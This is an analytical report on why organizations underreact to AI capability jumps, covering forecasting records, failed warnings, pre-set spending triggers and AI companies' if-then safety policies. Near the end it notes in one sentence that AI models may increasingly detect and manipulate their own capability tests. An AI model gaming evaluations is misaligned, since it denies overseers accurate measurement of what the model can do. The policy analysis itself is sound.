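A flat budget doesn't show why managers held back, but other records can help.

An organization that is slow out of prudence should still move faster on cheap, reversible steps than on expensive, permanent ones. If a company takes nine months to approve both a $20 monthly subscription and a $10 million overhaul, the value of waiting can't explain the delay on the subscription. A prudent organization should also respond sooner in departments where delay would do more harm.

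It should also buy options, which are small investments that make it quicker or cheaper to act later. Suppose K and d are both $10 million and p is 40%, so the rule favors waiting. Acting now has a 60% chance of wasting $10 million, an expected loss of $6 million. Waiting has a 40% chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $4 million. If spending $1 million on a trial and staff training would cut the delay loss to $2 million, the expected loss from waiting would be $1 million plus 40% of $2 million, or $1.8 million. An organization that spends nothing here has underreacted, even though it is right not to commit the full $10 million.

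Britain's AI taskforce of 2023 was an option of this kind, because it gave the government people who could judge later models. The small sums that most of Ramp's customers spend on AI could be one too, if somebody is learning from the tools. But a tool that is cheap to start using can be expensive to leave. Microsoft offered federal agencies a "free" security upgrade after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and Dudley takes from this the lesson that there is no free lunch. Dudley also points out that agencies have since signed deals for AI tools at reduced prices. Before counting a discounted trial as an option, an agency should work out what it would cost to move its data and staff to another supplier.

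An organization that is gathering information will have evidence of it, such as test results from its own work, a person responsible for repeating the tests when a new model comes out, and decisions that changed as a result. A folder of articles about AI is much weaker evidence. Trials can also become a way to avoid a decision, as when a company runs one pilot after another without saying what result would lead it to buy.

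The most useful sign that a slow response is right is a written statement, made in advance, of what would change the decision. An accounts department might record that it will move invoice matching to an AI agent once the agent makes fewer than 1% errors on 1,000 of the department's own invoices, in two tests three months apart, and that it will review the decision in June whatever the results. If the agent passes both tests and the department still doesn't make the move, an outsider can conclude that something other than missing information is holding it back. Without such a statement, managers can always say they are waiting for more evidence.

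The American response to Mythos does badly on these signs. A government unsure how much the model mattered had a strong reason to keep its security staff, because an agency can dismiss experienced people faster than it can replace them. The administration was still proposing further cuts at CISA in August, giving up options while the uncertainty was high. Even if other agencies were better placed to respond, the value of waiting can't justify the cuts, because staff cuts like these are among the hardest decisions to reverse.

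## Can forecasts get organizations to act before a jump?

An agency that requests money 18 months before it can spend it has to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Good forecasts would let it budget for a capability jump in advance, if its officials acted on them. Enough AI forecasts have now reached their target dates to judge their accuracy, and research on warnings about wars, attacks and famines shows how officials tend to use such warnings.

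### The record so far

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of 172 questions that have answers so far. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems later achieved.

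| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise at such odds means little, but four in the same direction mean more. They aren't four separate errors, though, because better language models caused all of them.

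The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought it would cost $3.50. It cost $7.50. An organization therefore can't correct forecasts by always assuming that technology will arrive sooner than predicted.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. An office with no AI specialists can therefore make a respectable forecast with little effort by extending a published trend line.

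The institute has since built a standing panel of more than 330 AI experts and 60 superforecasters, which it surveys monthly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems, so the model beat the 2026 forecast by only about three correct answers.

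The panel's forecast was low again in spring 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest software task that AI could finish 80% of the time was one that takes an expert 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, even though Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview thirteen days before the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8. The forecast had therefore left room for only 18 more minutes of progress in the almost eight months that remained.

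Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public expected the slowest progress, followed by AI experts. Company leaders expected slightly too fast a pace, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18. Todd, a member of the panel, also expected progress to be too slow. For FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score was 94% by September. Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as continuing the trend of a rise from 2% to 4%, but a steady exponential trend would produce a rise from 10% to 20%.

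Some forecasters predicted AI progress well. For 2025, 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, predicted scores on five tests. Half of them expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also nearly exact for a test of machine learning research, a little too high for one coding test, and 20 points too low for a test of hacking skills.

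Forecasters predicted the consequences of AI less accurately than its test scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Budgets depend much more on consequences like these than on test scores.

Boards are more likely to hear a famous prediction than a panel's median forecast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most famous. The target dates for five have passed, and four of those predictions were too early, including the one that radiologists would be obsolete. A manager who remembers these misses has some reason to discount AI forecasts, even though careful forecasters have mostly predicted progress too late.

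### Reading the question

A forecast's wording can also mislead. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd thinks AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives only a 2% chance of a solution by 2027, largely because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, recognizes a solution only after it has been in print for two years. Mayland's forecast will probably earn an excellent score, but a company that read it as the chance that AI would be capable of such mathematics by 2027 would have been badly wrong.

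Even professionals misread these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, because the announcement presented panelists' guesses about their colleagues' future opinions as probabilities of the events themselves.

Forecast ranges can be unreliable too. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. When the forecasts were too optimistic, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Open Philanthropy, 2023). If the ranges had been accurate, outcomes between the 10th and 50th percentiles would have been four times as common as outcomes below the 10th. An organization that prepared only for outcomes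 inside the stated ranges would often have been unprepared for what happened.

### Do forecasters move too little?

A forecaster who is always ten points too low but moves by the right amount after each piece of news is biased, not slow to react. Economists separate the two with a test from Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*. Let x be the outcome, F₁ an early forecast of it and F₂ a later one. Across many forecasts, the test fits

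x − F₂ = α + β(F₂ − F₁) + random error

The left side is the error that remains after the revision. The constant α measures any steady bias, and β measures how strongly the revision predicts that error. Suppose forecasters raise their prediction of a test score from 40 to 50, and the score turns out to be 55. They moved 10 points when they should have moved 15, so the remaining error is half the revision. If that happens regularly, β is 0.5. In general, forecasters have moved 1/(1 + β) of the way. A β of zero means revisions are the right size on average, and a negative β means forecasters overshoot. For American inflation forecasts, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a β of about 1.2, so the average forecast moved less than half as far as it should have.

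A positive β doesn't prove poor judgment. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* explains that Coibion and Gorodnichenko think forecasters respond sensibly to limited or noisy information. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, 2020) applied the test to both individual and average forecasts. They found that individual forecasters typically overreact to news, while the average forecast underreacts.

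Individual forecasters can overreact to new information while their average forecast underreacts. Suppose each forecaster gets a private reading of how much a score will rise, and half the variation in these readings is error. Each should move their forecast half as far as the reading suggests, but everyone moves 70% as far, so each overreacts. Because the errors are separate, they cancel in the average. The average reading is therefore correct, and the average forecast should have moved the whole way instead of 70%. An organization that listens to one excited expert may therefore do too much, while one that follows a panel's average may do too little.

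Economists still dispute the finding about individuals. Fuhrer, using some of the same survey data, found that individuals significantly underreact too. The size of the news may matter. In a study of companies' sales, *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022), forecasters underreacted to ordinary news and overreacted to very large news. Augenblick and colleagues' card experiments showed nearly the reverse, so we can't safely use either result to predict how people will revise an AI forecast after a jump.

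Published forecasts may also hide changes in forecasters' views. According to *Lumpy Forecasts* (2025), professional inflation forecasters leave their figures alone for a while and then revise them by a lot, and the published number can differ from what they believe. An organization that follows such forecasts may therefore get news in bursts, and budgets also change in bursts.

Nobody appears to have published the error-on-revision test for AI forecasts. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes a related check for Metaculus questions in general, testing whether a rise in a forecast one day predicts another rise the next. *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023) applies the economists' method to a language model's forecasts about the economy rather than about AI. The test needs people to forecast the same outcome at least twice before it happens. Asking the same panel repeatedly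 could provide such forecasts, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may help separate genuine changes of mind from noise.

The first question the expert panel answered twice, in 2025 and nine months later, was how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and nobody will know until 2040 whether that change was too small, too large or about right. Forecasts of when AI will match people at most work have moved both ways. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, most of the forecasters shown chose earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, and several chose later ones in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. If forecasters had simply moved too little each time, their dates would have kept moving in the same direction.

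### Why good warnings fail

Even excellent forecasts may not get organizations to act. In other fields, officials have often had good warnings and done little with them. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) shows that American officials had many signs of a Japanese attack in 1941, mixed with many others that pointed to different targets. Richard Betts argued in 1978 that the worst intelligence failures come most often from the leaders who receive the analysis, and less often from the analysts.

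Histories of failure leave out the warnings that worked, but Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) also covers attacks that the authorities prevented. Dahl found that broad warnings of a growing danger seldom led to action, however good they were. Officials acted when a warning was precise about who, where and when, and when they were already willing to listen. Most AI forecasts are broad warnings, such as "AI will find software flaws better than most experts by 2027", which gives a hospital no specific task.

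In conflict prevention, the person who receives a precise warning may lack the power or will to act on it. In January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, the commander of UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled headquarters about an informant who described hidden weapons and plans to kill Tutsi. Dallaire wanted to seize the weapons, but headquarters refused, wary after the deaths of peacekeepers in Somalia a few months earlier. The genocide began in April. In *Warning about War*, Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto caution that hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were. They treat a warning as an attempt at persuasion that depends heavily on trust between the people giving and receiving it.

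The funding response to Somalia's 2011 famine is the closest match to a budget punctuation. An American-funded early-warning network began warning of drought in August 2010 and continued as rains failed and food prices rose. Donors sharply increased funding only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. About 258,000 people died, many before the declaration. In *Managing Famine Risk* (2013), Rob Bailey of the think tank Chatham House blames the delay on incentives more than on a lack of information. An official who pays early for a famine that never comes has visibly wasted money, while other people suffer if the money comes late.

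Voters strengthen that incentive. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness saved an estimated $15 in later damage. A security official who requests money because of an AI forecast is asking for preparedness spending, which voters may not reward.

False alarms make people less likely to act on the next warning. In May 1973, Israel partly mobilized its army at considerable expense because of Egyptian troop movements, and no war came. In October, its leaders mistook similar movements for another exercise until it was nearly too late. AI companies' leaders often forecast advances too early, so an organization that mobilizes for every forecast will probably stop responding to them.

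### Forecasts that moved money

The clearest case of AI forecasts affecting spending is inside the companies that build AI. Researchers found around 2020 that a language model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its developer uses more computing power. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less. A developer can therefore estimate part of what a very expensive training run will produce before paying for it. This forecast has advantages that most lack: it concerns the company's own project, includes a price for that project, and goes to people who control the money.

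Outside the AI industry, documented cases of organizations acting on forecasts are hard to find. Vice President J. D. Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and Open Philanthropy paid for AI forecasts. Both examples show interest in forecasts, but neither shows that a forecast changed a policy or a grant. Organizations may use forecasts without saying so, and budget documents rarely list the predictions behind a figure.

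### If a model passes the test

A conditional forecast gives the chance of a consequence if something else happens. For example, if a publicly available model passes a certain hacking test by June, how likely are attackers to use AI against a water company in the following year?

Suppose that protecting the company costs $1 million and that being a year late would cost an extra $9 million if such an attack came. By the rule for the value of waiting, the company should act now if the chance of an attack exceeds 10%. Its security staff put that chance at 2% if no model passes and 30% if one does. If q is the chance that a model will pass, the overall chance is

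0.30q + 0.02(1 − q)

which exceeds 10% once q is above about 29%. An AI expert who puts q at 20% would tell the company to wait, because the overall chance is 7.6%. One who puts q at 40% would tell it to act, because the chance is 13.2%. The company has no good way to choose between them, and the two experts may argue for years. But they can agree that it should act if a model passes and wait if none does.

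Conditional forecasts also let each group work on what it knows more about. AI specialists can estimate when a model will pass the test, and the company's staff can predict what would then happen to its pumps. If progress speeds up, only the specialists' estimate needs revising. Officials can also agree on what they would do before anyone is frightened or has a position to defend.

People easily mistake a conditional forecast for an unconditional one. The expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050. The panel defines AGI as AI that outdoes a top-tenth professional at nearly all desk work for at most five times the cost. The 2050 date assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thinks is only 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived is nearer 2057.

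Preparation may take longer than the time between the test result and the harm. If protecting the pumps takes two years and attackers catch up in one, the company has to pick an easier test that models will pass sooner, or act on the date forecast instead. Forecasters also build a track record slowly, because a model either passes by June or doesn't, and they can check only the forecasts for the outcome that occurred.

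Tests can also become too easy to measure stronger models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted in January that by year's end AI would complete software tasks of about 24 hours half the time. By early March, METR's estimate for one model was already about 12 hours, but the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. No one could have judged whether the model met a condition set at 24 hours. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in their headline that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

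Karnofsky recommends that organizations go beyond forecasting by making if-then commitments, in which they promise in advance what they will do if AI gains a particular capability.

### One more signal to ignore

An organization that already ignores test results, news stories and consultants' reports may ignore forecasts too. In the threshold model, adding an indicator with a weight of 0.05 has almost no effect. Forecasts can also make the underreaction worse. If a panel's average forecast moves two thirds as far as it should, and managers respond to two thirds of that movement, the organization makes only about 44% of the adjustment it should.

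The best argument for forecasts is that they can replace other signals. A security office might stop circulating every AI announcement and instead follow three forecasts on questions its budget staff chose. People tend to react less to many small signals than to one strong one, so a single revised forecast may influence managers more than the dozen news stories behind it. Forecasts can also come on a schedule, unlike AI releases. A company that asks for updated forecasts every August has them in time for the budget that takes effect in January.

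Forecasts help organizations that lack time or information. They do little for an organization whose managers understand the danger but can't agree on who should pay, and nothing for one whose leaders have other reasons to ignore it. An accurate forecast of Mythos in early 2026 might have helped a hospital's security team argue for more staff. It probably wouldn't have saved CISA's budget, because the White House's quarrel with the agency was about the 2020 election.

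## What happens when spending is tied to a trigger in advance?

A trigger is a measurable condition, chosen in advance, that releases money or starts an action as soon as it is met. The aim is for the argument over who should pay to be settled before the signal arrives.

Governments and aid agencies have designed triggers for decades, mostly for recessions and disasters. The table lists four, the second of which Congress never adopted.

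| Trigger | Measure and threshold | Who certifies it | What it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended unemployment benefits, United States | Share of a state's insured workers drawing benefits: at least 5% over 13 weeks, and at least 20% above the same weeks of the previous two years | Labor Department, weekly | Up to 13 more weeks of benefits |
| Sahm rule payments, United States | Three-month average unemployment rate at least 0.5 points above its lowest level in the past 12 months | Bureau of Labor Statistics, monthly | Payments to households worth 0.7% of the economy |
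| Flood cash, Bangladesh, 2020 | Forecast that the Jamuna River will pass 20.35 meters within five days | Flood forecasting centers | About $53 per household |
| Pandemic insurance, World Bank | For a coronavirus: 12 weeks since the start, 250 deaths, 20 deaths in each of two countries, and exponential growth, among other conditions | AIR Worldwide, a company that models disasters | Up to $195.84 million |

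### Benefits that grow in a recession

Economists use the term automatic stabilizers for taxes and benefits that adjust to the economy without a new vote, such as ordinary unemployment insurance in the United States. A person who loses a job files a claim, and if the state approves it, they receive weekly payments for up to 26 weeks in most states. If a million more people lose their jobs, spending rises within weeks, even if Congress has not yet recognized a recession. The law requires payment on every valid claim, so nobody has to approve a larger budget first.

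Extended benefits, which Congress created in 1970 for people who use up the ordinary ones, depend on a statistical trigger and have a worse record. The trigger compares a state's unemployment rate with its average over the previous two years, so the benefits can stop while unemployment is still high. Suppose a state's rate doubles from 3% to 6% and stays there. In the first year, 6% is twice the average of the previous two years. In the second year, it is a third higher than that average. In the third year, it is no higher, so the extra benefits stop, although just as many people are out of work. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had to let states compare their rates with a third, earlier year to prevent this.

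Congress has changed the threshold for other reasons too. In 1981 it raised the required rate from 4% to 5% as part of a drive to cut spending. In later recessions it usually passed temporary extensions, partly because the trigger had taken effect in few states in time.

### The Sahm rule's false alarm

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the government automatically send households money at the start of every recession. The plan needed a simple, quick signal, and Sahm's rule had marked the start of each American recession since 1970 within a few months.

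On August 2, 2024, a weak jobs report pushed the reading to 0.53 points, above the threshold. Sahm told reporters that day that the economy was probably not in a recession (Daniel 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). The rule does not distinguish between unemployment that rises because employers want fewer workers and unemployment that rises because more people are looking for work, as Sahm explained in a column summarized by Fortune (2024). Immigration had recently added many job seekers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* also warned that the link between a half-point rise and a recession is based on a pattern in a small number of past cases, not on theory. The economy kept growing, and no recession followed.

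If Congress had adopted the plan, the Treasury would have owed households roughly $200 billion for a recession that never came, and the payment would have depended on rounding. The usual calculation uses unemployment rates rounded to one decimal place, but the commentator Mike Shedlock got 0.49 using more decimals, according to the encyclopedia article *Sahm rule*. Reason, a libertarian magazine, was relieved that Congress had never adopted the idea, given a federal debt of $35 trillion.

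A law could let a panel of economists veto a doubtful signal. The panel would probably have been right in 2024, but it might also have vetoed a correct signal in early 2008, when many economists still doubted that a recession had begun.

Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez designed an alternative to Sahm's rule that also uses job vacancies. It usually signals earlier and works for recessions as far back as 1930, but it still tends to cross its threshold only after a recession has started. Employ America, a policy research group, points out that such rules are built to avoid false alarms, so some risk of recession exists before they trigger. They help a government respond to a recession but not prevent one.

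### Cash before the flood

In 2020 the United Nations tried using a trigger to release money before floods caused harm along the Jamuna, a river in northern Bangladesh. It had already agreed with its partners which forecast would start payments and who would do what, and its emergency fund had set the money aside. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) evaluated the result in *The Importance of Being Early?*.

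The first of the two triggers, with ten days' notice, released no cash. It required a forecast chance above 50% of a three-day river flow of a size that occurs about once in five years. The forecast met it on July 4, and the World Food Programme began phoning 40,000 poor households, listed from earlier aid, to check their names and payment accounts. The second trigger, with five days' notice, committed the agency to pay, and the forecast met it on July 11. More than half of the recipients got their money on July 14, three days before the river's predicted peak. In 2019, cash from the same fund had arrived 100 days after that year's peak.

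Each household received enough money for about two weeks of food. Recipients were 23% more likely than others to move their livestock to safety. Months later, about 11% of them reported having gone a whole day without food during the flood, compared with 29% of those who got nothing. About three months after the payment, children had eaten three meals the previous day in 84% of recipient households and 80% of the others. The gap had closed by five months after the payment, as the other households recovered.

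Pople and colleagues could compare households that got cash with households that didn't only because the program's speed left some people out. The agency had time to sign up just one of 16 mobile payment companies, so it paid 23,434 households and missed others on the same lists whose accounts with that company didn't work. The two groups looked alike, except that recipients had slightly more schooling. But the researchers had no data from before the flood, so they can't rule out hidden differences. They also couldn't test whether the same cash would have helped less a week or two after the flood, which is what an aid agency most needs to know.

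Conditions in Bangladesh also favored the scheme. River forecasts there are very accurate. A false alarm would have wasted little, because the money would still have gone to poor families who spent most of it on food. An organization that loses little by acting wrongly should act on weaker evidence, according to the rule for the value of waiting.

### The pandemic insurance that paid late

The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when donors had taken months to raise money. Part of it was insurance. Investors bought bonds, and if an outbreak met set conditions, some of their money would go to the poorest countries instead of back to them.

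China reported the first cases of the new disease on December 31, 2019, so the 12-week condition alone ruled out a payment before late March. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the outbreak first met the condition on exponential growth on March 31, but AIR Worldwide also needed the following week's data and reported on April 16. A committee divided the money among 64 countries on April 27, and the last of it reached them by September 30.

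When the outbreak met the conditions, the poorest countries had 4,653 known cases, 0.62% of the world total. That count may make the payout look earlier than it was, because many of those countries could do little testing. By April 24, three days before the committee allocated anything, they had 35,195 known cases, more than seven times as many, according to the World Bank (2020).

Officials who could use their own judgment moved sooner. The World Bank announced emergency lending on March 3 and approved the first projects on April 2, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2020), a group that monitors the bank. When reporters asked about the insurance in March, the bank's president, David Malpass, replied, "We're not the ones that declare," the aid news service Devex reported.

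The insurance had also paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018, which killed more than 2,000 people. Almost all of them died in Congo, so the outbreak never met the condition of 20 deaths in a second country. The facility gave $50 million toward the response in 2019 from a separate cash fund that its committee could spend case by case.

The conditions were strict partly because investors charge more when a payout is more likely. If they charged only their expected loss, $196 million of cover would cost about $10 million a year with a 5% yearly chance of a payout and $39 million with a 20% chance. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums over the life of the insurance and did not renew it after July 2020.

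### Why some triggers paid on time

A trigger can't release money until the measure it depends on changes. River forecasts come before the flood, and claims for unemployment benefits follow a layoff within days, but deaths follow infections by weeks and then take time to count. Requiring several conditions at once adds to the delay. If an outbreak has an 80% chance of meeting each of five independent conditions by a given date, it has only a 33% chance of meeting all five.

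The measure should also be hard for interested parties to influence. Recipients can't raise a river's level to collect $53 or change the national unemployment rate. The pandemic facility did reasonably well here because an outside company certified the data, so manipulation did not cause its delay.

Both the Bangladesh scheme and the pandemic facility had money ready and left officials little choice about whether to pay, but they differed in what was left to do once the conditions were met. In Bangladesh, the World Food Programme had lists of recipients and began checking them a week before it had to pay. The facility's committee still had to choose the countries and amounts, and then aid agencies had to arrange the transfers.

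The drawback of setting money aside with little discretion is that it goes out even if the measure is wrong, as the Sahm rule shows. That is tolerable for a $53 payment to a poor family and much less so for $200 billion. Four cases are also a small sample, and all of them concern events that people had observed many times before. No one has decades of records on AI capability jumps to use in choosing a threshold.

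### If-then commitments at AI companies

AI companies have used triggers mainly to start safety measures, not to release money. Their safety policies are the best-known examples of the if-then commitments Karnofsky recommends. If a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance.

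The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far from the capability thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were ready. One threshold was the ability to give people with basic scientific training significant help in making biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards the policy required, including filters that block dangerous requests.

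Eight days before that release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that the threshold would require, so that it no longer had to protect the model against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing the model, not from a few employees stealing it. That may be right, but a company that can revise a requirement just before it applies has kept much of its discretion.

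The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Some fixed problems. The original policy called for testing every three months, which left teams too little time to improve the tests, so the company extended the interval to six months in 2024. The company also stopped naming the tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. That made the measurements more accurate but the trigger less binding, because the company now decides both what to measure and whether the result meets the trigger.

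The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the second list unilaterally. It reasoned that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI thinks it is better to admit such limits than to leave promises in place that a company won't follow, but isn't sure the change will do more good than harm.

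Anthropic has also had trouble defining its threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also meets it if AI's contribution plausibly makes progress at least twice as fast as both the pace the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. In July 2026 the company clarified that steady progress would not count, even if only AI was keeping it steady. Suppose a measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold a year. A chip shortage would cut this to threefold, but AI systems doing research restore it to ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, because growing ninefold is the same as growing threefold twice. But growth is no faster than normal, so the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic reasons that the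 trend would continue without accelerating, and runaway acceleration is the danger it wants to catch. But an outsider watching how much of the research AI does would have expected the threshold to be crossed much earlier.

OpenAI has had a similar policy since December 2023. In April 2025 it dropped the two lowest of its four risk levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It also stopped tracking the risk that a model could persuade people to act against their interests, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found that argument entirely unconvincing. The new version of the policy also let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

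OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards to use. In 2026 the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a model under development, and it announced this the next day. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model, Astra, was the company's first to reach the Critical threshold. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

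The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, is dated two days later. The earlier warning had given the company time to prepare stronger safeguards, much as the ten-day flood forecast gave aid workers time to phone households. An outsider can't tell whether, or by how much, the threshold delayed the model, because only OpenAI knows when it would otherwise have released it.

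Google DeepMind's framework, first published in 2024, includes a similar early warning. It defines critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below each one. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

These triggers have made companies act, but they lack much of what made the flood scheme reliable. The thresholds describe abilities in words, and the company that wants to sell the model decides whether it has them. Models, unlike rivers, can also interfere with the measurement, and Anthropic acknowledges that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for a national system of rules for advanced AI left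 threshold definitions and measurement methods largely unspecified. The proposal gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law.

### A wait between models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a simpler kind of trigger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company that finishes training a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to keep AI systems from building ever better successors without human involvement or understanding.

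Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own models. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended), according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Once the wait begins, nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is, and anyone with access to the company's records can count the days. The hard part is deciding which models require a wait. If a company released five models, each 15% better than the last by some measure, it could say that none was significantly more capable than the one before, though the fifth would be twice as good as the model before the series. The rule would need a fixed reference point, such as the last model that completed a wait.

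Estimates suggest that the wait would slow AI progress only modestly, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Those figures generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Both estimates use a model built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent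 models would be.

Lifland considers even the 14-day version useful as practice. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it nearly too inadequate for words. The wait would also give governments and businesses outside the AI industry little extra time. A U.S. agency needs about 18 months to prepare a budget, and the proposal restricts how a company uses a model in its own research without restricting when it sells the model to the public.

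### What the new laws measure

Several recent laws rely on companies' own frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. They can still loosen a threshold, but within 30 days of any substantial change to the framework they must publish the new version and their reasons. Amodei names two similar laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, and argues that transparency is no longer enough.

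The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its results on capability tests. This comes closer than California's law to tying duties to measured capability, although the Commission still has to make a judgment.

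Computing power has some of the strengths of a river gauge as a trigger. A company knows the figure before it starts training, and regulators can check it against records of chips and electricity. But it doesn't measure what the model can do. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, and a model took 10^26 calculations in 2026, an equally capable model would need only about a ninth as many in 2028, well below California's threshold.

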